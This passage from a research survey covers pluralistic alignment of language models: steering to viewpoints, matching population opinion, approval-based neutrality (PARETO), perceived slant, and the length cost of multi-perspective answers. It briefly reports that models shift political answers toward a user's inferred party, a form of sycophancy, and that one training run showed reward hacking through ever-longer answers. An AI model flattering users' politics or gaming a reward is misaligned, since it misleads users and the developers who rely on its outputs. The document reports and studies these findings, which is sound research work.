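Neither project taught its model when a single answer is right. Hoffmann and colleagues left out topics with a scientific consensus, and every situation in Fu and colleagues' training data has at least five perspectives. A model trained only on questions with several good answers could easily start to treat every question that way. Sorensen and colleagues ran a simple check on a model they had trained on ValuePrism. They wrote ten plainly bad situations and ten plainly good ones, and confirmed that the model found no values in favour of the bad ones or against the good ones. Twenty situations are too few to be conclusive, but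 a developer could run a longer version of this check, with settled factual questions added, before releasing any model trained to cover viewpoints by default.

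## Answers steered to one viewpoint or matched to a population

A multi-perspective answer doesn't meet every need. A council member preparing for a debate on rent control may want only the tenants' case, argued in full. A journalist may want to know how many residents agree with it. The council member's request calls for steerable pluralism, where a model answers faithfully from a specified viewpoint. The journalist's is closer to distributional pluralism, where a model sampled many times gives each answer as often as people in a population do.

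### Scoring a requested viewpoint

To score steering, researchers need questions for which they already know what answer a viewpoint implies. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, used two datasets. In ValuePrism, which Fu and colleagues also used for OP-GRPO, the model reads a situation, such as stealing food to feed orphans, and a value, such as the right to life, then decides whether the value supports the action, opposes it, or does neither. In OpinionQA, which takes its questions from Pew Research Center surveys, the model predicts the most common answer within a group, such as liberals.

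The table gives the percentage of correct choices on the value judgments.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning, no training | 62.4 | 65.5 |
| Training on correct choices | 77.1 | 78.8 |
| Training on human-written reasons and choices | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Training on machine-written reasons and choices | 76.9 | 76.1 |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | 81.1 | 81.3 |

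In the last method, the model writes its reasoning and a choice, and gets a reward of 1 if the choice is correct and 0 otherwise. This method also did best on OpinionQA, scoring 72.3% with Llama and 70.2% with Qwen. GPT-4.1, a much larger model that received no extra training, scored 76.5% on the value judgments and 66.3% on OpinionQA. However, the Llama and Qwen models were trained on labelled examples from the same datasets, and a developer may not have such examples for a new kind of viewpoint.

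A correct choice also doesn't guarantee a good argument. Zhang and colleagues gave another model only the reasoning that the trained Llama model had written, and it reached the same conclusion as Llama 77.3% of the time. With GPT-4.1's reasoning, it reached the same conclusion as GPT-4.1 96.2% of the time. The researchers read 20 of the mismatched cases, and the reasoning in all of them weighed several perspectives. Weighing perspectives may be good in general, but a council member who asked for the tenants' case would get a muddled version of it.

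### When steering exaggerates

OpinionQA, scored this way, rewards a model for treating a group as if it had one opinion. If 55% of liberals choose an answer, a model that always gives this answer for liberals gets full marks. Wu and Bodhwani suggest a stricter test, which compares the model's answers with the group's actual spread of opinion, both before and after the instruction:

$$\text{Improvement} = D(\text{default answers},\ \text{group}) - D(\text{steered answers},\ \text{group}).$$

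Here *D* measures the distance between two distributions of opinion, and the steered answers are those the model gives when told to answer as a member of the group. A positive result means the instruction brought the model's answers closer to the group's.

Suppose that 60% of a city's tenants support rent control and 40% don't. By default, the model's answers split evenly. When told to answer as a tenant, it supports rent control 95% of the time. If the distance *D* is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's percentages and the tenants', it grows from 0.10 to 0.35, so the result is 0.10 − 0.35 = −0.25. The model moved in the right direction but overshot, so it now describes tenants less accurately than before.

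Wu and Bodhwani also recommend testing questions on which groups hardly differ, because a model that invents a difference there is relying on a stereotype. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) found that adding a demographic label to the prompt did not consistently bring models closer to the opinions of individual groups. For a debate speech, naming the position and its reasons is probably safer than naming the group. The prompt "Argue that sudden rent increases force families to move" is less likely to produce a stereotype than "answer as a tenant".

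### Why fair summaries need steerability

A model also needs steerability to give a multi-perspective answer, because it must write some paragraphs from viewpoints it doesn't favour by default. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested how training that favours one side affects this ability. They used everyday dilemmas with two possible actions, each expressing one end of a cultural scale, such as individualism or collectivism. They trained copies of three models towards one end and then asked them to answer from the other.

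As training went on, the models increasingly chose the favoured action even when instructed to choose the opposite. They also lost the ability to recognise which action fitted the opposing view. For Llama 3.1, both abilities fell to near zero. The researchers then trained this model on recognition questions alone, and both abilities rose to over 90% on new questions, while the model largely kept its trained default. A developer may therefore be able to give a model a default without removing its ability to represent the alternatives.

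Most of these tests were multiple-choice. When the models wrote freely, the loss appeared later in training, and some versions could still argue for a view after they had stopped choosing the action that matched it. The training was also deliberately one-sided, unlike that of commercial models. Still, *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) reports a milder problem in ordinary instruction-trained models. The study tested how well models use information in the prompt, such as a person's earlier survey answers, to predict that person's next answer. Across 76 comparisons on this and similar tasks, instruction training significantly reduced accuracy in 35 and raised it in only 7.

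A model that can't predict what a collectivist would do in a family dispute will probably write a poor paragraph on the collectivist view, even if the prompt asks for paragraphs of equal length. Before relying on a two-sided template, developers could test whether the model can match arguments and decisions to the viewpoints it will have to summarise.

### Steering that nobody requested

A model can also adjust its answer when a user has only mentioned their politics. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) reports on 30,990 responses from six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It compares the models' answers with those of Democrats and Republicans on 500 survey questions that divide Americans by party. In some runs, the question followed a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following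 question."

On the 30 most divisive questions, they also asked the models which answer the user wanted to hear. The table gives the range across the six models for the first measure and the average for the second.

| What the user said | Answers closer to Democrats' | User seen as wanting the Democratic answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about politics | 70–77% | 75% |
| "As a progressive Democrat" | 85–93% | 87% |
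| "As a conservative Republican" | 14–43% | 19% |

On a measure that accounts for the distance between answer options, the conservative cue moved the answers eight times as far as the progressive one. Much of this difference may arise because models that already answer like Democrats have little room to move further left. The models that leaned furthest left at first also moved furthest right, which fits this explanation. Törnberg and Schimmel add that the models seem to treat users as left-leaning by default, so their answers change little when a user confirms it.

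Some models may have treated the sentence as a request for a conservative answer. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributed, but doubt that it explains everything, because the models predicted that a user would want the Democratic answer even without any instruction. The models also had to choose a single letter, so they couldn't present both sides. But PluralEval found that models leave out opposing views once a user reveals a belief, which suggests that longer answers shift too.

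Outside experiments, people rarely state their party before asking a question, but a chatbot may draw on earlier conversations. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, tested the effect of this memory just before the November 2026 midterm elections. In the study, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races put the same election questions to their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, which were not told whether memory was on, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

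With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. The researchers repeated each question to separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation between answers. An answer with memory differed from one without by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory differed from each other, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since their sources and tone hardly differed.

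These results are preliminary and the effect is small. Readers would struggle to notice it because each one sees only their own answer. Under OpenAI's rules, its models should take a side only on explicit request, but this rule is hard to enforce when the slant comes from what an answer emphasizes. A developer could check for this slant before each release by repeating CITP's comparison with memory on and off.

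### Matching a population

For distributional pluralism, researchers compare two sets of percentages. A common measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences:

$$\text{TV}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|.$$

Suppose a town asks its residents about phones in schools, and a model answers the same question 100 times in separate conversations.

| Answer | Residents | Model | Difference |
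|---|---|---|---|
| Ban them all day | 55% | 80% | 25 points |
| Ban them only in lessons | 30% | 15% | 15 points |
| Let each teacher decide | 15% | 5% | 10 points |

The differences add up to 50 points, so the distance is 0.25. To match the town, 25 of the 100 answers would have to change from an all-day ban to one of the other two options.

A model can make serious errors even when the distance is small. If the model answered 55%, 45% and 0%, the distance would be only 0.15, although the model would never give the opinion of 15% of residents. Wu and Bodhwani describe another case, with two equally large groups, where 80% of people in one group and 20% in the other choose an option. A model that reverses the two groups has a distance of 0 for the combined population but is wrong by 0.6 about each group. A researcher who cares about either group has to check it separately.

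Even with a perfect match, a parent who asks once sees only one of the three answers. The parent would have to ask in 15 separate conversations to have a 90% chance of seeing the teachers' option at least once, or in 45 with the model in the table.

### Stating the shares in words

The model could instead tell the parent that 55% of residents want an all-day ban, 30% want a ban in lessons and 15% would leave it to teachers. Models are better at stating such percentages than at producing answers in those proportions. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) asked five models to estimate how groups such as Democrats had answered survey questions. The best result came from Anthropic's Opus, whose written percentages were a distance of 0.226 from the group's actual answers. Giving every option an equal share would have scored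 0.363. GPT-4's distance was 0.229 when it wrote percentages, but 0.550 when the researchers measured its probability of choosing each option.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a similar gap with GPT-4o on 100 Pew questions. When the model answered as 100 different simulated people, the distance between the combined answers and the survey results was 0.46, compared with 0.22 when it was asked once for the percentages. The simulated people were too consistent. In a smaller test that asked each simulated person the same question 50 times, 57% of the person-question pairs produced the same answer every time. Even when told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, the model chose A in all 200 attempts.

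The stated percentages are still rough. A distance of 0.22 is nearly as large as the one in the phone example, where the model stated a 55% majority as 80%. A parent who reads "about 80% of residents support a ban" might conclude that the question is settled. This is another reason for the model to cite a poll when one exists.

### Training for variety across samples

Some uses need many separate answers that vary as people's answers do. Jang and colleagues measured how well OLMo 2, an open model, could answer in stated proportions at different stages of its training. The average distance between its answers and the target proportions rose at every stage after the initial training on text, from 0.236 to 0.442. More random settings couldn't correct this kind of mismatch in GPT-4o, because the model often assigned almost all the probability to one option.

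*Spectrum Tuning*, by Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, therefore changed the training. They gathered data from over 40 sources, including individual people's survey answers and repeated random draws, set some sources aside for testing, and used the rest to train models that had only learned to predict text. Each training example contains a description and several outputs from the same source, so the model learns to fit the whole range of outputs instead of one best answer. In 21 comparisons on new datasets, the trained models matched the target percentages better than the original models in 10, equally well in 10, and worse in 1. On tasks with many valid answers and no examples in the prompt, the trained version of Gemma produced about 40 different valid answers in 100 attempts, compared with 6 for the ordinary instruction-trained version. However, the models trained with this method generally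 did worse than instruction-trained ones on standard tests of ability.

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, started from an instruction-trained model and used GRPO, the method that compares a group of responses to the same prompt. Scoring the group as a whole doesn't work, because every response gets the same reward and none stands out. Instead, each response *i* with the answer *x_i* earns

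$$A_i = 2\,\big(q(x_i) - \hat{p}_{-i}(x_i)\big),$$

where *q* is the target share of that answer and *p̂₋ᵢ* is its share among the other responses in the group. With the percentages in the phone example, an answer for an all-day ban earns about 2 × (0.55 − 0.80) = −0.5. An answer for a ban in lessons earns +0.3, and one for teachers' choice earns +0.2. GRPO then subtracts the group's average, and training makes the rarer answers more likely.

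The researchers trained a small Qwen model this way, on prompts that stated how people in a country had answered a question or which colours of ball an urn contained. On new prompts of both kinds, training removed 80% to 92% of the error beyond what chance would cause. On an unfamiliar task about book preferences, it removed 61% to 72%. Most of these prompts supplied the percentages, so the results mainly show that a model can learn to follow a known distribution. When the prompts left them out, training still removed 56% to 69% of the error. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 2.1 points.

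Models can also learn the opinions themselves from survey data. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026), training on some of the OpinionQA questions reduced a very small Llama model's average Wasserstein distance on unseen ones from 0.22 to 0.13. This measure also counts how far apart the options are, so the figures aren't comparable with those above. The training carried over better to more closely related topics. A version that Jo trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost some of its creative ability, so developers may want to keep such a model separate from a general chatbot.

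### Choosing a kind of pluralism for each use

The best default for a single reader with an open question is usually a multi-perspective answer, with poll figures where reliable ones exist. Steering is useful once the reader asks for one side. For example, the parent might read the three views on phones and then ask for the best case for leaving the decision to teachers. The parent's own politics should not change which views appear in the first answer.

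Writing tasks often require steering from the start. A student who must oppose rent control in a debate needs a persuasive speech, and a model that keeps returning to the tenants' case for rent control fails the task. A novelist who wants twenty residents to discuss a plan at a town meeting also needs their views to vary, or all twenty may make the same speech. The proportion holding each view matters less here, since the novelist can decide how many residents support the plan.

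A simulated survey has to estimate what proportion of people would give each answer. If a researcher wants only the totals, asking the model for percentages is cheaper and more accurate than simulating each respondent. If the study requires individual responses, Jang and colleagues found that varying the order of the options, the wording and the layout of the prompt reduced the distance from 0.46 to 0.36 at no extra cost. *Prompts to Proxies* (Wang, Khoo and Wang, 2025) instead creates many simulated people, weights them using real answers to some survey questions, and predicts the answers to the remaining questions for about $0.80 per survey.

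These tools are useful for trying out a survey but much riskier as a replacement for one. A town that has never polled its parents about phones can't check the simulated percentages against real answers, so it should ask the parents before it changes the rules.

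## How readers receive multi-perspective answers

A model's answer about rent control may cover every main view and still displease the people who hold them. Supporters may resent the paragraph that presents the opponents' case, while opponents may find it weak. Researchers can only learn how readers react by showing answers to people on both sides. Stray and colleagues ran a very large experiment of this kind, and they also define a neutral answer by readers' approval.

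### Maximum equal approval

Stray (2025) proposed the definition before the experiment, in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*. Under this definition, as many people as possible on each side of a controversial topic should say that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage who say so should be the same on each side. Stray called this maximum equal approval and compared it to a numerical version of Wikipedia's neutrality policy.

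To apply it, let *s₁(x, y)* and *s₂(x, y)* be the two sides' average approval of response *y* to question *x*, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first step is to discard any response that another one beats, meaning that one side likes the other response more and the other side likes it at least as much. The responses that remain form the Pareto frontier, *P(x)*. On the frontier, neither side's approval can rise without the other's falling. The second step is to choose the response on the frontier with the smallest gap between the sides:

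$$y^*_x = \arg\min_{y \in P(x)} \big|s_1(x,y) - s_2(x,y)\big|.$$

Here is an invented example for the rent control question.

| Response | Supporters' approval | Opponents' approval | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for rent control | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Argues against it | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Gives both cases, but a weak one against | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Gives both cases equally well | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
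| Refuses to answer | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |

The refusal has the smallest gap, but the first step eliminates it because both sides prefer the response that presents both cases equally well. That response has the smallest gap of the four that remain, so it is the neutral one by this standard.

Along the frontier, one side's approval rises as the other's falls, so if a model could write every possible response, exactly one on the frontier should get equal approval from both sides. Experiments test just a few responses, so the choice of measure can matter. Suppose the frontier has two responses, one with approval of 0.60 and 0.62 and the other with 0.70 and 0.61. The first has the smaller gap, although the second raises one side's approval by 0.10 and lowers the other's by only 0.01. A rule that maximises the lower of the two scores would pick the second. In practice, Stray and colleagues got much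 the same results with that rule, with the gap, and with a ratio of the two scores.

Their main reason for wanting equal approval comes from conflict mediation, where a mediator needs both sides' trust. They would rather have one source of information that everyone trusts than rival sources each trusted by one camp. They also appeal to John Rawls's idea that people should choose rules without knowing their own position in society. Someone who didn't know whether they would be a tenant or a landlord would have no reason to favour either.

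Equal approval gives a side with 10% of the population as much weight as a side with 90%. Stray and colleagues see this as a protection for minorities, though their formula also allows weights in proportion to numbers. Some legal scholars object to this kind of formal equality because treating a powerful group and a weak one alike can preserve the imbalance between them. Stray and colleagues reply that the less powerful group is often the smaller one, and so gains from equal weights. They add that openly favouring one side would drive the other away, and that people often dispute which side has more power. The first reply doesn't always work, since few people would call landlords the weaker group in a city where tenants outnumber them.

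### What readers approved of

Stray and colleagues tested the standard on 20 American disputes, including abortion, gun control, school vouchers and a universal basic income. They chose disputes that depend on values and used a common survey question on each one to divide people into two sides. For each dispute they took ten questions, nearly all from Reddit posts, and lightly edited them. Two were neutral, and the others leaned mildly or strongly to one side. For example, "Do you agree or disagree with the death penalty?" is neutral, while "Why isn't affirmative action racist?" leans against affirmative action.

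Each of the 200 questions had eight responses of up to about 150 words. Five were the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote one argument for each side and the balanced response described earlier, with one short paragraph per side. The researchers removed bold type and large headings so that layout would not influence the ratings.

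The PARETO dataset contains 208,152 ratings from 7,434 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant stated a position on four randomly chosen issues and read one AI response on each, without knowing which model had written it. Participants then rated seven statements about each response, such as "I approve of this AI response" and "This AI response is fair", on a five-point scale.

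The table gives average approval on a scale from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 1 ("strongly agree"). A score of 0.68 is an average slightly below "agree", which counts as 0.75, and doesn't mean that 68% of readers approved. The "conservative side" of an issue is everyone who took the more conservative position on it. Most participants were on the conservative side of some issues and the liberal side of others.

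| Response | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues where it was on the frontier | Issues where it had maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |
| GPT, conservative case only | 0.74 | 0.48 | 85% | 0% |
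| GPT, liberal case only | 0.47 | 0.75 | 70% | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% | 60% |

Readers liked an argument for their own side best, but they liked the balanced response nearly as much. On each side, approval was about 0.06 lower for the balanced response, whereas it fell by about 0.27 when the response argued for the other side. These figures suggest that a company that switched from GPT's default answers to the balanced response would gain more approval on the conservative side (0.08) than it would lose on the liberal side (0.03).

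Grok's default answers show why a small approval gap isn't enough. On average, the two sides approved of them almost equally, but the answers reached the frontier on only one issue in 20. The average also hides leanings that cancel out. Grok's answers did better with the liberal side on abortion and universal basic income, and better with the conservative side on deportation and taxing the wealthy.

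Ratings of fairness changed even less than approval. Agreement with "This AI response is fair" was at most 2% lower on average for the balanced response than for an argument on the reader's own side. Because readers found a one-sided argument for their own side about as fair as a balanced answer, asking them whether an answer is fair is a poor way to detect omissions.

Every issue had at least one response that scored above 0.60 with both sides, and on hate speech and school vouchers the best responses reached 0.70. Approval from both sides was harder to get on abortion, where the conservative side's approval was 26% lower for the balanced response than for an argument for its own side. On moving police funds to social services, the liberal side's approval was 14% lower by the same comparison. Stray and colleagues conclude that these readers disapproved of including the other side at all.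 That is plausible because both sides had equal space, but the arguments may not have been equally good, and the scores can't distinguish between the two explanations. The figures for single issues are also less certain than the averages, since only about 186 people rated each type of response on each issue.

Participants approved of answers less when the question was charged, especially the default answers. But they were judging replies to a stranger's question. A supporter of affirmative action who reads "Why isn't affirmative action racist?" may want the model to challenge the wording, while the person who posted the question probably wanted the model to take the worry seriously. The experiment measures the reactions of onlookers much better than those of the person who asked, who is a chatbot's actual user.

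### When another view lowers approval

Adding a view from the window can only raise a response's coverage score. Stray and colleagues object that the score therefore misses two drawbacks. A new paragraph may lower approval among a group the response already represents, and a longer response is harder to read.

Suppose a response on rent control gives the tenants' and the landlords' cases, and each group's approval is 0.70. The developer adds the case for rent subsidies. The model shortens the other two cases to make room, and approval falls to 0.64 in both groups. If the window holds four views, coverage has risen from 0.50 to 0.75, so a developer who looked only at coverage would see a clear improvement.

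The objection is stronger against the definition of coverage than against OvertonBench, which relies on readers' ratings. If tenants rated the longer response lower, its measured coverage could fall too. Equal approval between two sides has a separate weakness, because the score doesn't count the approval of residents who want subsidies. A developer could leave their view out of the answer without lowering the score.

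The formula can include more than two groups, and Stray and colleagues suggest choosing them by justified representation, the proportional standard described earlier. However, their experiment used two sides on every issue, so it didn't measure how quickly approval falls as an answer grows from two views to four or six. A developer would need that figure to decide how many views to include.

### Perceived slant

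Another large study measured how readers perceive slant, the degree to which a response seems to favour one political side. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had 24 models answer questions on 30 political topics. They collected 180,126 assessments from 10,007 Americans, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Respondents compared pairs of anonymous answers. The researchers asked them which answer was more biased, or whether both or neither were, and then in which direction, as Grimmer explained in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*.

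Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that Republicans and Democrats both thought nearly all the models' answers leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. When asked whether the United States should keep the death penalty, a model from Alibaba answered that abolition would promote fairness and show that human life always has value. The answer did not mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime, and readers judged it left-leaning. The facts in such an answer can all be right, but readers seem to have noticed which considerations it left out.

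The researchers also told models to take a neutral stance. One of Google's models then gave strong arguments for both sides of the death penalty question and noted that states remain divided. Across the study, readers, especially Republicans, saw less slant in such answers. They also rated the answers as higher in quality and trusted them more, Harrison writes. The instruction also made readers more interested in using the models in future, though the researchers describe the increase among Republicans as modest.

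It is less clear what readers were responding to. The instruction made models use words such as "complex", "careful" and "balance" more often. Such cautious language could make an answer seem less slanted even if it gave no more of the other side's reasons. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare an answer that only sounds cautious with one that gives both sides' reasons in plain, confident language.

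Hall reports in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that, in a second round of the study, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers they judged unslanted much higher in quality than answers they judged slanted, including those slanted their own way. This appears to conflict with PARETO, where readers slightly preferred an argument for their own side. PARETO is the better guide to what causes approval, because its researchers decided in advance which side a response would argue for. In the slant study, readers judged the slant themselves, and someone who thinks an answer is bad may be quicker to call it biased.

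The two studies also differ on Grok. In the second round of the slant study, from late summer 2025, readers placed it furthest left among the major models. In PARETO, it was the only model whose default answers did not win clearly more approval from the liberal side. The studies used different versions, questions and measures. Readers can approve of an answer they consider slanted or dislike one in which they see no slant.

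Companies still need to ask people whether answers seem politically biased, despite the expense. Hall reports that language models' grades for political bias often differ from readers' perceptions. This is a problem for the company tests described earlier, in which models do the grading.

### Trust and changes of opinion

Stray argues that a multi-perspective answer can change a reader's mind and still be neutral. A developer could train a model to have no effect on anyone's opinion, but the model would then have to hide good arguments, or even lie, whenever the truth might persuade someone. People who learn that a carbon tax would cost them less than they thought may reasonably come to favour it more, so counting changed minds is only a first step in judging whether an answer is neutral.

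Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, compared a balanced chatbot with two one-sided ones. They had 83 students discuss whether economic growth can help environmental protection. Each student first talked to one of the chatbots, all based on GPT-3.5, for five to ten rounds. In each round, the balanced chatbot gave one argument for the student's position and one against it. The opposing chatbot always disagreed with the student, and the reinforcing chatbot always agreed. The student then discussed the same topic by text with a person who was in fact a research assistant. The assistant began by disagreeing and gradually moved towards a consensus.

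| Chatbot | Students | Trust in the chatbot (1 to 7) | Changed opinion after the chatbot | Later replies to the person that expressed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 29 | 5.49 | 31% | 39% |
| Opposing | 27 | 4.56 | 59% | 31% |
| Reinforcing | 27 | 5.17 | 33% | 49% |

The results on trust are the firmest. Students trusted the opposing chatbot significantly less than either of the others. Even though half of the balanced chatbot's arguments went against them, they trusted it at least as much as the one that always agreed.

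The evidence of opinion change is much weaker. Sixteen participants changed their minds after using the opposing chatbot, compared with 9 for each of the others. Song and colleagues found a significant difference between the opposing and balanced groups, but a single test across all three groups gives a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. They also report the difference between the opposing and reinforcing groups as significant in their summary table but not significant in the text.

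A third of the students changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that only agreed with them, which suggests that something other than its arguments caused some of the changes. Moving from "agree" to "not sure" counted as a change, and some students may simply have thought further about a question they had never considered closely. Without a comparison group that talked to no chatbot, or discussed something else, it is impossible to tell how many of the nine changes in the balanced group came from the chatbot's arguments. The figures also may not apply to abortion, because few people have strong personal feelings about the topic the students discussed, economic growth and the environment.

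Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, used deliberative polls to judge whether changes of opinion are welcome. In these polls, a random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts and then answers the survey again. People on different sides can accept this process without agreeing in advance on where opinion should move. If chatbots move opinion in the same direction as these polls do, that is some evidence that the chatbots' influence is benign.

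The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. Of these, 29 concerned public policy, such as taxes, voting rules and energy, and 36 concerned how chatbots should behave. They assigned each of 4,088 Americans one of 12 topics and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel.

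About 44% of the people who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, their answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on public policy and 1.30 points on chatbots, counting movement in either direction. The average shift on each proposal tended to go the same way as in the deliberative polls. This association was significant for both kinds of proposal but did not appear among the people who had talked about travel.

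The conversations did not bring people's opinions closer together, though. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls but was practically unchanged (+0.03) after the conversations with models. The overall spread of opinion narrowed in the polls. It widened slightly after the conversations, but not significantly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may tell users what they want to hear more often than a political opponent would, but did not test this.

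*DeliberationBench* provides only indirect evidence about multi-perspective answers. The researchers used the models in their default state, except for an instruction not to reveal their names, and did not report how many views each reply contained. The conversations may have moved opinion in the same direction as the polls because the models presented several sides, or because they supplied facts that participants lacked. An experiment that assigned people to balanced or one-sided versions of the same model could distinguish these explanations.

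Readers may also respond to who appears to hold a view. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports an experiment in which American Democrats and Republicans had chatbot conversations that went against their expectations, with either disagreement from their own side or agreement from the other side. These conversations reduced polarisation. A multi-perspective answer could apply this by mentioning, where it is true, that some landlords support rent control and some tenants oppose it. Many answers instead assign each view to the group readers expect to hold it.

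### Approval and being well informed

Readers can approve of an answer without learning much from it. PARETO's participants rated how well a response summarised the issue, but they were not tested on what they had understood. The slant study did not check whether readers of the neutral answers could afterwards explain the other side's case. Liking an answer also may not predict its effects. In *DeliberationBench*, participants rated GPT-5 as less enjoyable and less compelling than most of the other models, yet the six models' influence on opinion did not differ significantly.

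Stray and colleagues expect equal approval to encourage accuracy, because readers will object to weak arguments for their own side and to misleading arguments for the other. They present this idea as a hypothesis for future work. It seems most likely to hold when each side knows the subject well. If an answer on rent control overstated how much new housing a city could build, and both tenants and landlords believed it, neither group's approval would fall.

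Hall makes a related point about slant, that readers may see a false answer as neutral and a true one as biased. Free Systems gives an example from February 2024, when someone asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had affected society more negatively. Gemini called both bad and left the decision to the individual. Tuning a model only to seem neutral could produce more answers like that, so readers' approval is a sensible standard only for the parts of a question that evidence can't settle.

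The participants also differed from ordinary users. They were paid to read to the end, and PARETO's participants were mostly women and younger than Americans in general. The researchers balanced the sample by political leaning, raising the payment for conservatives from $2.25 to $3.00 when too few signed up. This balance makes the comparison between the two sides more reliable, but it can't show how people who avoid paid surveys would react.

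Most participants also read only one response on each issue. A loss of 0.06 in approval looks small after one reading. Over months of use, it might lead some people to switch to a chatbot that agrees with them, which no participant in PARETO could do. The loss might also fade as people got used to seeing both sides. Participants who approved of a response were more likely to say they would trust the model and use it again, but answers given after twelve minutes are weak evidence of how people will behave over a year.

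Nearly all of these results come from the United States, and a model may write a different answer in other languages. *Clash of Languages* (2026) reports that the language of the prompt changes where text a model presents as neutral falls between the model's own versions of the two sides. A balanced answer that does well with Americans in English would therefore need to be tested again in Hindi or Portuguese. Even within the United States, users may not see the fixed texts that participants rated. CITP found that ChatGPT's memory moves answers slightly towards the user's own party.

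A more informative experiment would have people use either a balanced chatbot or an ordinary one for several weeks to ask their own questions. At the end, the researchers could ask each person to write the best case for the side they reject, and have people on that side judge it. This would measure whether readers had understood the other view, which approval ratings can't do.

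## What these answers cost in length and directness

Stating a viewpoint with its main reasons takes about 60 words. Two viewpoints therefore take about 120 words and six take about 360, not counting an introduction or conclusion. Adults silently read roughly 240 words a minute, and a voice assistant speaks about 150.

| Viewpoints | Words | Reading time | Listening time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 30 seconds | 48 seconds |
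| 4 | 240 | 1 minute | 1 minute 36 seconds |
| 6 | 360 | 1 minute 30 seconds | 2 minutes 24 seconds |
| 10 | 600 | 2 minutes 30 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 19 | 1,140 | 4 minutes 45 seconds | 7 minutes 36 seconds |

The lower rows are realistic. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six viewpoints on gun control, nearly ten on the average political question and 19 on firing government workers. If a phone screen holds 120 words, an answer with two viewpoints fits on one screen and an answer with six takes up three. Readers can skim, but someone using a voice assistant has to listen for two minutes before the sixth view begins.

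Six views at 20 words each would take up the same space as two at 60, but each would have room for little more than a position and one reason. Stray and colleagues think answers should include only significant positions, because including every position would produce "overwhelmingly long answers full of minor distinctions".

### How training can add length

Training for coverage encourages longer answers, because each extra viewpoint is another chance to match the reference list. OP-GRPO has no length target or penalty, only a limit of 8,000 tokens.

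*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* compares training runs of Qwen2.5-3B with and without the reward for uniqueness. The runs diverged after about step 20. Answer length stabilised with the reward but kept growing without it, and the extra text did not improve coverage. Fu and colleagues describe this growth as reward hacking, meaning that the model pursued the reward without doing what they wanted.

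Models that gave longer answers didn't score higher either. The table shows each model's average answer length and its score on the reference viewpoints.

| Model | Tokens | Reference viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B (an open OpenAI model), prompted for several views | 897 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, prompted for several views | 806 | 21.2 |
| Modular Pluralism with Qwen3-14B | 784 | 39.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained | 349 | 45.6 |
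| Qwen2.5-3B, trained | 327 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained | 314 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted for one paragraph | 162 | 16.6 |

Training more than doubled Llama's score while cutting its answers to less than half their length. Part of the difference in length comes from the prompts, since the one for several views specified a detailed analysis in "well-developed paragraphs".

The figures for the trained models also exclude the list of viewpoints that each model writes before its summary. In the published answer about playing video games, the list is about 290 words long and the summary about 270. A developer could hide the list, but would still pay to generate it, and the user would still wait for it. The summary covers ten perspectives in about 24 words each. On privacy, for instance, it says only that people should be free to play without interference. That is quick to read, but it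 doesn't explain why someone might hold that view.

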